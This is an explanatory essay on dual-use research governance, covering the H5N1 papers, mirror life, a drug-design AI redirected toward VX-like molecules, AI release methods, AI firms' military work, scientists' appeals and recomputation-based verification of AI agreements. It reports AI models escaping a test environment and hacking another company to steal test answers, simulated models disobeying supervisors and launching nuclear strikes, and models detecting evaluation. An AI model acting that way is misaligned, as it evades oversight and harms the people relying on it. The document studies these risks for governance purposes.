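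On 30 March 2012 the board reversed itself, after the teams revised their papers and the World Health Organization advised full publication. It approved Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6, provided he clarified some points. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the members disagreed partly about what Fouchier had shown. The majority thought the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, while the minority thought some were both and that the paper could help someone misuse them soon.

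They also disagreed about whether publication would help defend against the virus. The majority argued that knowing the mutations could help officials watch for dangerous strains in animals, and that countries where the virus was common might stop cooperating if the United States withheld health information. The minority replied that existing surveillance could not spot such a virus before it spread, and that mutations found in a laboratory might distract officials from the ones that mattered in nature. This was a strong objection, because the findings could protect people only if someone was equipped to use them.

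Both sides wanted a way to give sensitive results only to people who needed them. The board said there was a "critical need" for one and that the obstacles were largely legal. Without it, the choice in practice was between publishing everything and publishing a version that left out what health officials might need. Both papers had appeared by the end of June.

Flu researchers had meanwhile voluntarily stopped such experiments in early 2012. They resumed about a year later, and MDedge's *H5N1 flu researchers lift self-imposed moratorium* quotes Fouchier as saying that all 40 people who signed the letter announcing the pause also signed the letter ending it. They argued that a virus able to spread among mammals could emerge in nature anyway. Their unanimity is weak evidence that the benefits outweighed the risks, because they were judging their own field. *Nature* said in an editorial that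 the question was not fully resolved. In Virology Blog's *End of moratorium on influenza H5N1 research* (2013), a virologist called the pause a mistake from the start, made only to calm public concern.

The board concluded that it had been asked too late and recommended that reviewers look for such problems early in a project, instead of when a manuscript is ready to print.

### A warning before the discovery

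The scientists who warned against mirror life in December 2024 acted much earlier. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and life on Earth almost always uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In *Science*, 38 researchers argued that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that the predators of ordinary bacteria might be unable to eat it. It could then spread through the environment and infect many species, including humans.

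Nobody can yet make mirror bacteria. Some of the researchers estimated in Think Global Health that the capability is 10 to 30 years away, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) gives the same range. Several of those who signed the warning had hoped to create mirror bacteria one day, but they knew of no scientist who still had that goal. After a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 2025, nearly 100 other researchers, funders and policymakers joined them in stating that nobody should create mirror life unless new research shows convincingly that it would not pose severe risks.

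The group published a technical report of about 300 pages alongside the warning. The report could in principle have helped someone with bad intentions, but they would have had to wait at least a decade to use it, whereas funders and governments could respond immediately. Restraint was also easier for these researchers than for Joliot, because they were giving up a distant goal, while he would have had to hide a result that rivals were about to publish.

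In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), two of the first members of the NSABB, assess mirror life using three questions they had developed for experiments on dangerous viruses. They ask whether the research addresses a serious threat to humanity, whether suitable experts have weighed its benefits and risks, and whether scientists can minimise the danger. They find that individual mirror molecules largely pass, since they could be used in long-lasting drugs and cannot reproduce. Mirror organisms fail because scientists may find safer ways to make the same molecules, and because even a remote chance of escape is unacceptable if the result could threaten human existence.

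The danger from mirror bacteria is still a prediction. Imperiale and Casadevall note that parts of the immune system can respond to some mirror molecules. They also raise the possibility that mirror microbes already exist undetected and that nature may therefore be able to cope with them, but they know of no evidence that such microbes exist. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* (2026) criticizes the debate for dwelling on the dangers and sets out possible benefits. But waiting would do little to hold back science if most of those benefits are available from mirror molecules made in other ways.

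The Asilomar statement is not legally binding. Its supporters want governments to turn it into law but admit it is unclear where a law should draw the line between useful molecules and steps towards an organism. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* also calls for companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and RNA.

### Forty thousand toxic molecules

In 2021 the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, to speak about how criminals or governments might misuse drug-discovery AI. The company's program, MegaSyn, proposes new molecules and normally avoids toxic ones. For the conference, Fabio Urbina and his colleagues made it favour toxicity and look for molecules similar to the nerve agent VX. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules, including VX and several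 other known chemical weapons. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, they ran it on a 2015 Mac.

The team described the experiment in a journal in 2022 but left out details of the method, though the reviewers could see them. Ekins, a member of the team, says in *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?* that the journal and reviewers asked for further cuts. The company never made or tested any of the molecules, and it refused to share the list of them when several people emailed to ask. In effect, it published the warning and withheld the data, as the NSABB had first wanted for the flu papers. It could do this because no health official needed the list.

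Critics said the result showed less than the headlines implied. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, pointed out that the program predicted toxicity but could not reliably predict whether a molecule could be made at reasonable cost. A weapon also needs many properties besides toxicity, and governments that want nerve agents already have lethal ones. He added that specialists had long known they could reverse such a program's goal. He feared that alarm about the result would lead to rules that hindered drug research without making anyone safer.

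*Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022), which shares a co-author with the original paper, also suggests that an attacker would find known agents easier to make than new ones. It notes that any new substance made as a weapon would still be illegal under the chemical weapons ban.

Ekins considered the rediscovery of VX a validation of the method. It shows that some of the predictions were right, but it is weak evidence about the thousands of unfamiliar molecules, because the team had steered the program towards molecules like VX. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, concludes more carefully that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect a drug-design program, but did not show that its new molecules were toxic. The ease of redirection is enough to justify a warning to companies, which is what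 Ekins says he wanted. Urbina's team admitted that they had never thought about misuse before the invitation.

### Releasing AI models

A company that releases an AI model gives people a working tool as well as information. It can release the model in several ways, which differ mainly in whether it can later reverse the decision.

| Method | What users receive | Can the developer reverse it? | Main weakness |
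|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | The whole model, to run and alter on their own computers | No | The developer cannot stop misuse or remove a dangerous ability |
| Staged release | Smaller versions first, the full one later | Only before the last stage | Others may build an equivalent in the meantime |
| Restricted access | Answers from a model on the developer's servers | Yes | Outsiders depend on the developer's rules and cannot fully examine the model |
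| Data exclusion | A model trained without certain dangerous data | Not if the weights are open | Someone with the missing data can train the model on it |

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote passages of text. It feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam, so at first it released the weights of only a small version. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. OpenAI released larger versions in steps and the complete model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then other researchers had published a similar model. The delay gave people time to study the risks, but it is hard to say whether it prevented any harm.

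By 2026 AI developers had better evidence of danger. On 7 April Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, then its most advanced model, because it could find and exploit unknown security flaws in software. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) also cites an industry safety report on several other developers that had added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make chemical or biological weapons.

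Restricted access comes close to the mechanism that the NSABB lacked in 2012. The developer can let some people use a model without giving them a copy, watch for misuse, and withdraw access. This works particularly well for software flaws, because defenders who learn of a flaw first can often fix it before attackers find it. Health authorities cannot protect a population from a new virus nearly as quickly.

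Before releasing a model, developers can try to remove a dangerous ability by excluding the relevant data from its training. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from many forms of life and published with open weights in 2025, left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* (2026) examines this approach in chemistry and distinguishes three kinds of user. Ordinary people lack the skill to replace the missing data. Committed small groups, such as the Aum Shinrikyo cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, might have some skill and equipment. Governments can rebuild the data or train their own models, so exclusion is unlikely to stop them.

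Exclusion can also remove useful abilities. As *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (2026) points out, a model that can design antibodies against flu could also help someone make a virus more dangerous. Its title proposes "upstream" reviews of risk and benefit. These would apply the lesson of the flu papers by examining a model before anyone builds it.

The argument over open weights became a public dispute in July 2026. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a letter dated 24 July, which Microsoft organised and 235 companies signed, including Nvidia, Amazon and later OpenAI. The signatories argued that closed models can also fail or fall into the wrong hands, and that outsiders may not notice. They said open weights let many researchers look for faults and develop safeguards, and they warned against leaving a critical technology to a few providers. Anthropic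 did not sign. Three days after the letter, it said it had never called for a ban on open weights, but it warned of cyber and biological attacks and of authoritarian governments gaining more powerful AI than the United States. It also wanted action against companies that train their models on large quantities of a rival's output.

Both sides had commercial reasons for their views. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers, and Anthropic sells access to closed models, but their arguments still deserve an answer. Outside scrutiny is valuable, and researchers who can inspect a model only on its owner's terms may miss what the owner would prefer to hide. A company with sole control of a very capable model also gains power over its customers and governments that depend on it.

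The main argument for restraint is that nobody can recall open weights. If a model turns out to help with biological weapons, its developer can correct the version on its own servers but not the copies that people have downloaded. For most models this risk is small, and the benefits of openness are a good reason to release them. For a model that could help a novice cause mass deaths, it makes sense to restrict access first and let independent experts test it, because the developer can still publish the weights later.

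Such a policy leaves open who decides which models are that dangerous. In 2012 a public board voted on the flu papers and published its reasons, including those of the members who were outvoted. Anthropic made the decision about Mythos Preview itself, and a competitor with a similar model could have decided differently. Herzog and colleagues write that the industry has often stopped short of restricting its own valuable models. They propose a standing forum in which developers and outside security experts would jointly judge which model abilities need limits. The forum would face the problem Szilard had with Joliot, because a single developer outside it could release what the others had agreed to withhold.

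## AI researchers, military work and joint appeals

Companies that build AI models employ most of the people who could judge whether a model is too dangerous to release. Many of these people own shares in their employer and have signed confidentiality agreements. Both civilians and armies buy the systems they work on. In 2026 more than a thousand of them asked the US government to help prepare a way to slow their industry down. The same year, one of their employers sued the US Department of Defense over how the military may use its product.

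### Experts with shares

The seismologists of Project Vela depended on Pentagon money, and the Finnish chemists who wrote the Blue Books depended on their foreign ministry. But neither group earned its living from the weapons governments wanted to ban, and verifying a ban would require people like them. Researchers at an AI company, by contrast, are paid to build the technology an agreement would restrain.

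Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, went public on 19 November 2026, so its filings show how much its staff have at stake. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, reports that employees held about 1.8 billion stock options and over 1.1 billion other share awards, together worth nearly $250 billion at the offer price. The company had about 5,300 employees. Estimates of how evenly they share this wealth differ. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* cites one firm's estimate that 96 per cent of staff hold more than $1 million each, and another's count of roughly 2,800 current and former employees with that much in shares they already own outright.

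Staff could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day and up to another 35 per cent after the company's annual results. A researcher with $10 million in shares who sold as many as these rules allow would still have $5.5 million in shares, and she would lose $1.1 million if an international limit on AI training cut the price by a fifth. No government seismologist in 1963 faced a similar loss. But a limit could also raise the price by keeping out competitors, so her shares do not always give her a reason to oppose one.

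Secrecy also works differently with AI. Senators could hear the secret figures on Soviet earthquakes behind closed doors. Under an executive order of June 2026, American AI developers can give the government access to a new model for 30 days before release, but Brookie, deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues point out in *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* that the arrangement is voluntary.

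Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* summarises a July 2026 workshop of 20 specialists. Participants observed that AI companies increasingly influence which forms of restraint people consider realistic, although these companies often know little about nuclear weapons. Governments need to learn more about how commercial AI systems work.

### Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used machine learning to identify objects in drone video, and Google supplied some of the software. In the spring of 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. That June Google said it would not renew the contract. It also published a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, though it remained willing to do other military work.

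The protest changed Google's conduct but did not stop Maven, because the Pentagon could continue it with other contractors. Nobody outside Google could enforce the company's pledge, and Google dropped it in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Two senior executives argued at the time that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments that share their values to support national security.

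The protesters may not have been typical of their profession. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 machine learning researchers in 2019 and found overwhelming opposition to work on lethal autonomous weapons but much less to other military uses, especially logistics. In a 2020 survey by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, most AI professionals at American companies were positive or neutral about Pentagon-funded projects. Both surveys are now old, and people who have joined the field since may think differently. Anthropic alone grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026.

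### The dispute over Claude

Anthropic had accepted military work. It signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and American forces used Claude in classified systems. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an Al Jazeera report that they used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Talks failed, and on 3 March 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. This let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own contracts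 and stop other contractors from using it in defence work.

Anthropic challenged both designations, and two courts reached opposite results:

- On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation. She found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety.
- On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of what it had said in public.

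The two courts also applied different laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in Washington covers manipulation by "any person". The Washington majority therefore did not require evidence that Anthropic meant harm, though the dissenting judge would have.

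Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the government's evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that a model might refuse to cooperate during combat and that people might die as a result. It also held that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain the military even if the company had no access to the model afterwards. By that reasoning, a safeguard that researchers build into a model can count as a security risk.

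Few people would dispute a government's right to buy elsewhere if it dislikes a supplier's conditions. The supply chain risk designation went further by also restricting what other companies could use. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer ask whether the same logic would cover a logistics contractor that refuses to send staff into a war zone without protection.

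On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

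### For and against defence work

The main democratic argument for defence work is that voters can remove a government but not a company's engineers. If every supplier could veto military operations, defence policy would depend on the opinions of whichever firm had the best model. Bethe raised a similar objection to collective refusal during the Cold War. Supporters also argue that rival states will use AI in war regardless of what American researchers do, and that a country without military AI would be easier to attack.

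Some defence work also helps arms control, as Project Vela did. The participants in the Pugwash workshop thought AI could help analyse satellite images and identify possible nuclear tests.

The first objection to military uses of AI is that the technology is unreliable. Anthropic told the Pentagon that AI was not yet dependable enough for autonomous weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes experiments in which language models played national leaders in simulated crises. In a 2024 study, all five models tended to escalate, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear attacks. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes.

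These simulations used models that companies have since replaced, so they are weak evidence of how often a current system would fail. A July 2026 incident is more worrying because it happened outside a simulation. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked into another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the test they were taking (Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

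Keeping a person in charge is only a partial remedy. If software filters what an officer sees and frames the options, and the officer has only a minute to decide, the officer's approval is a formality. Fujimoto and Benz cite the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who in 1983 correctly dismissed a computer warning of five American missiles. Petrov could overrule the system because he distrusted it and had time to think. His case shows the value of being able to overrule a system, but it doesn't show that most officers would have judged the warning as well as he did.

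The case for defence work is strongest for logistics, intelligence analysis and treaty monitoring, and weakest for weapons that choose their own targets and for nuclear command. A researcher could consistently accept the first kind and refuse the second, as many in the 2019 survey seemed inclined to do. But someone who improves a general-purpose model improves it for every buyer. A chemist could refuse to work on nerve gas and make fertiliser instead, but a researcher who makes Claude better at planning cannot choose who will use it. That depends on the company's contract, which is why the dispute over two clauses mattered so much.

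### Four appeals

AI scientists have issued joint warnings for years. In 2023 hundreds of them signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that compared the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no particular measure, but later appeals have been more specific.

| Appeal | Who took part | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| International Dialogue on AI Safety, Venice, September 2024 | Computer scientists and policy experts from China, North America and elsewhere | Emergency agreements between states; proof of safety before release; research on verification |
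| Rome Declaration, 16 July 2026 | An assembly of more than 200 people, including Nobel laureates, nuclear experts, religious leaders and AI company staff | A treaty against "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command; means to monitor and halt AI that improves itself |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 28 July 2026 | 1,134 AI company employees at launch | American support for an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of AI development |
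| Scientists' letter, 13 October 2026 | About 400 scientists from 34 countries | An international body to set containment standards and keep a register of security incidents |

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are an unofficial channel much like the early Pugwash Conferences. The third meeting, in Venice, included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio from Canada and Andrew Yao from China. According to IT-Online, the participants wanted a wide range of governments and philanthropists to fund verification research, to keep it independent and credible. The research was still at an early stage two years later, when the signed statement "Pacing the Frontier" said that the world lacked the tools to control the pace of AI.

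Pugwash helped organise the Rome assembly (Pugwash, *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War*). The declaration's weak point is the word "reckless", because any government can say it is adding AI to its nuclear forces carefully. The Pugwash workshop, held the day before the assembly opened, produced a clearer rule that AI must never make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Its participants thought governments should agree on this even if they could not yet verify it. Inspectors would find it very hard to tell real human control from a formality, but a shared rule could still influence how governments design their systems. Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, quotes a researcher who said the declaration's value would depend on governments turning it into rules. Her September report names no government that had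 begun to do so.

"Pacing the Frontier" drew the most attention because its signers included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signers feared that AI could soon automate AI research and advance faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

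The signers of the 2026 letter did not ask anyone to slow down now, or specify how dangerous AI would have to become before a slowdown or who would decide. They made no promises about what they would do themselves if Washington declined. The American physicists who signed the 1985 pledge against the Strategic Defense Initiative gave up research money. Signing the 2026 letter required much less sacrifice, especially once Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed it.

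*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by thezvi, reproduces Andrew Trask's estimate that the signers made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of staff at Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind. The staff totals come from LinkedIn and are approximate. The low percentages do not show that most staff opposed the letter, because some who agreed with it may not have signed. They also do not support the claim of a consensus, even though the number of signers had risen to 1,324 by the time Willison described the letter.

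Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the letter played down the danger. He argued that engineers who disagreed about whether a bridge would collapse would not begin a joint statement by praising the better commutes it could bring. The blogger thezvi replied that milder wording won more signatures. Szilard also softened his 1945 petition to attract more signers, and gained only 11.

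Nolan reports that the US government had already forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI to postpone the full release of another, though it had published few rules for doing so. In September six companies signed a White House accord on safety, but it is voluntary and has no formal means of enforcement. It covers the companies' own precautions and does not provide the international tools requested in the letter.

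The scientists who wrote in October considered such voluntary commitments inadequate. According to CNA, they wanted developers to keep new frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first and to accept independent oversight. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not a threat to human existence. He may be right about the cause, but containment standards are meant to prevent engineering failures. His objection is more relevant to "Pacing the Frontier", whose signers feared losing control of AI altogether.

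Four days before the October letter appeared, the European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that existing EU law was sufficient to deal with rogue AI. Two days before the letter, the Trump administration lifted its block on American companies giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models. That made outside testing easier, but the scientists still did not have the international body they wanted.

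### Builders who ask for brakes

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky on the executives who signed "Pacing the Frontier": "It is their company. They could just stop."

The signers answer that a company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals. Suppose two companies each score an outcome 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 1. Racing scores one point more whatever the rival does, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer 3. A company in this position can sincerely want a rule that makes both slow down, even though it would not slow down alone.

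But companies can do more alone than this argument implies. OpenAI paused training after the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. When Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and would not bend to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's 5,300 employees are worth over $50 million each after blockbuster IPO*). The promise is welcome, but shareholders and competitors will test it, and a company can easily withdraw a promise, as Google did with its pledge on weapons.

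Another suspicion is that the leading companies want rules that only they can afford. If compliance costs $50 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of it, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend half. A limit on frontier AI would at first restrict only the leaders, because small companies do not train such models, but it could also prevent anyone from overtaking them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped to shape the letter's wording, so it is reasonable to read the letter partly as a company document.

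Opponents of controls have interests too. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, criticised rival companies for spreading gloom about AI on the day his chief scientist signed. Motives alone therefore cannot settle the argument. A proposed rule is better judged by whether it exempts small developers, whether outsiders set the standard, and whether the companies that asked for it would have to stop when they fail to meet it.

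Critics asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. The signers asked for an international effort, which answers the objection only if the Chinese government takes part. Chinese scientists have joined the Dialogues on AI Safety, but they cannot commit their government.

### Speaking without permission

An employee takes much less risk by signing a letter her company supports than by revealing that the company is hiding a danger. Even so, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the launch list, shows that 267 of the 1,134 signers, almost a quarter, withheld their names. They may have feared their employers, public abuse or trouble with a future job.

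Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit papers to take back shares that departing employees had already earned if they criticised the company. It dropped this policy after journalists exposed it. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an appeal for a "right to warn". They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many dangerous uses of AI were still legal.

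California responded in 2025 with a law, SB 53. It bars large AI developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, and it requires an anonymous reporting channel inside the company. But the protection from punishment covers only staff responsible for managing serious safety risks, so an ordinary engineer who finds a problem may have none. Covered staff can turn to an authority outside their institution, which Mirzayanov could not do. The law cannot protect the value of their shares, which may fall if their warning is true.

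### Should AI researchers help lead arms control?

Fujimoto and Benz work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, so their position is more like that of Vela's seismologists than that of Anthropic's staff. They argue that arms control has reduced catastrophic risks before, but that its present methods are inadequate for military AI. They therefore call for new methods, and say AI researchers must take a leading role in developing them alongside experts in diplomacy.

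Their historical premise is partly right. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles, but the 1963 test ban did not end nuclear testing. Their claim that current methods fall short is better supported. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union had to give up its SS-20 missiles but could keep the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No comparable measurement can show that an AI model will never recommend a disastrous attack.

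Fujimoto and Benz conclude from this that no agreement would be enforceable if the parties let current models help make military decisions, because a model might deceive its own operators. They expect more from verification than it has ever provided, since inspectors counted missiles without being able to predict what a general would do with them. Governments could similarly agree to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions without knowing how each model reasons, though they would still need a way to check where the software was running.

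Their proposals include research on limiting the computing power that countries use for military AI without restricting civilian AI. They suspect that computing power predicts danger better in military systems than in general ones, and they want researchers to test this. The Claude dispute shows a flaw in the plan, because the Pentagon bought a general-purpose model that Anthropic had already trained. A limit on military training would not have covered most of the work that went into it.

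Fujimoto and Benz also raise a serious objection to their own case. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no verification system, partly because private industry is involved and most of the research is dual-use. Military AI shares both features, and software is even harder to inspect than a laboratory. Fujimoto and Benz reply that these obstacles make the risks more urgent, which is a good reason to attempt the research but does not make it more likely to succeed. The chemical weapons ban would have given them a better answer, because its inspectors visit private factories that make dual-use goods. They acknowledge that chemical treaties offer lessons but set them aside to keep the comparison with nuclear weapons simple.

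Their conclusion is sound if leadership means leading the technical research, as the Finnish chemists and the Group of Scientific Experts usefully did. In Geneva in 1958 and 1959, governments also asked scientists to settle partly political questions, and the experts divided by nationality. AI researchers could divide by employer as well as by nationality.

Fujimoto and Benz do not say which AI researchers should lead. Company staff know the most about frontier models, but they have shares and secrets to protect. University and government researchers are more independent but often cannot examine the models closely. The chemical industry offers a partial solution. Its companies let negotiators rehearse inspections in their plants but did not decide whether the treaty's rules were good enough. AI companies could likewise help design a check and open their data centres for trials, provided that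 people with no stake in the result judge whether it works.

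## Verification research for AI agreements

Testing a check on AI requires a rule precise enough for an inspector to tell whether someone has broken it. In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this will work. As with the Pugwash workshop's rule on nuclear weapons, inspectors could hardly tell real human control from a formality. Most verification researchers study narrower claims about what computers are doing.

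### What inspectors could and could not see

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives three examples of claims governments might want to check. Amodo is an engineering firm that builds verification equipment. In the table, training means producing a model, and inference means using a finished one.

| Claim | What inspectors could examine | What they could miss |
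|---|---|---|
| A training run uses the agreed code and data | Saved stages of the run, parts of which they can repeat | Another run on chips that the operator has not declared |
| These chips do only inference | Power use, network traffic and samples of the work | Answers from the model that help someone do banned research |
| The model in use passed the agreed tests | Whether it is the same model that took the tests | A dangerous ability that the tests did not reveal |

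Large AI projects leave physical traces. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Such a project needs a lot of electricity, its chips constantly exchange data, and its staff keep records. The chips come from a few manufacturers, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommended tracking chips instead of hoping to find secret data centres. Scher and Thiergart thought inspectors could start at once by counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none left the building.

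A model's capability is harder to establish. A test can show that a model can do something, but a failure may only mean that the testers asked in the wrong way. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that nobody can currently determine the upper limit of a model's abilities, and that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them.

Better methods of training and running models, usually called algorithmic progress, leave few traces either. Scher cites an estimate that about half the innovations behind two well-known models required less computing power than eight H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip. He knows of no reliable way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to learn which ones work at scale, which makes their research easier to detect.

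Algorithmic progress also weakens any limit on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. If methods become twice as efficient every year, then three years after signing, a developer could obey the limit and still produce a model that would have required eight times that much compute when the agreement was signed. Daley adds that developers can make a finished model more capable by letting it calculate for longer before it answers, without any new training run to declare.

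### Recomputation step by step

The best-developed idea for checking declared work is recomputation, in which a verifier reruns samples of the work on trusted hardware and compares the results. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a complete system for doing this. He assumes that the data centre's operator and the verifier are rival governments with excellent hackers. The paper is a working draft, and he invites experts to point out its mistakes.

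The system relies on hashes, which are short strings of digits that a computer calculates from files. Changing one letter of a file changes its hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. Once the verifier has the hash of a record, even without having seen the record, the operator can no longer alter it unnoticed.

1. The operator declares its work in a log. An entry might state that a particular stretch of network traffic contained a model's answer to one request.
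2. Devices called network taps copy all the data that enters or leaves a group of AI chips. They calculate a hash for each batch of data and send only the hashes to the verifier. The operator keeps the data.
3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and asks for the data behind them.
4. The operator feeds the data into a sealed set of computers inside its own data centre. These check that the data matches the hashes and the log. If data is missing or does not match, the operator has failed the check.
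5. The sealed computers run the declared calculation again, with the same model and the same inputs.
6. They compare the new result with the recorded one and check the work against the agreement, for instance to see whether the model was an approved one. The verifier receives only a brief verdict.

The results in the last step may differ slightly even if everyone is honest, because computers round numbers, and the order in which they add numbers affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, it rounds 1.004 down to 1.00 twice and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and adding 1.00 gives 1.008, which it rounds to 1.01. AI chips add enormous quantities of numbers, and the order can vary between machines.

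*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a similar method for customers of commercial AI services. The method requires hashes to match exactly but allows calculated results to differ by a small margin, which depends on how precisely the chips store numbers. A margin that is too narrow produces false alarms, while one that is too wide could let a slightly different calculation pass. The method also divides a training run into blocks that each start from a saved state, so a verifier can repeat one block without repeating the whole run.

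### How many samples?

Suppose an operator divides its work into a million segments and falsifies 1 per cent of them. The verifier reruns 300 segments chosen at random, which is only 0.03 per cent of the work. The chance that all 300 are genuine is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, so the verifier has about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one false segment.

| Share of segments that are false | Chance of catching one with 300 samples | Chance after 30 such rounds |
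|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 99.99% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 59% |

The last column shows why Cankaya thinks the verifier has an advantage. An operator who wants to cheat in secret must escape detection every time, because the verifier needs to catch it only once.

These figures hold only if the operator cannot predict which records the verifier will sample, or change them after finding out, and if a rerun always exposes a false segment. If a rerun exposes a false segment only 80 per cent of the time, the 95 per cent in the first row falls to about 91 per cent.

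Honest errors cause more trouble. Computers sometimes malfunction, for instance when a cosmic ray changes a stored digit. If one honest segment in 10,000 fails its rerun for such reasons, the chance of a false alarm over 30 rounds would be 59 per cent (last row of the table). The verifier can repeat the rerun to rule out a fault in its own computers. But if the fault happened in the original calculation, the segment will fail every time, just as a false one would. Cankaya proposes that both sides agree in advance on a procedure for deciding whether each failure was due to error or malice, but he leaves the details open because they are partly political.

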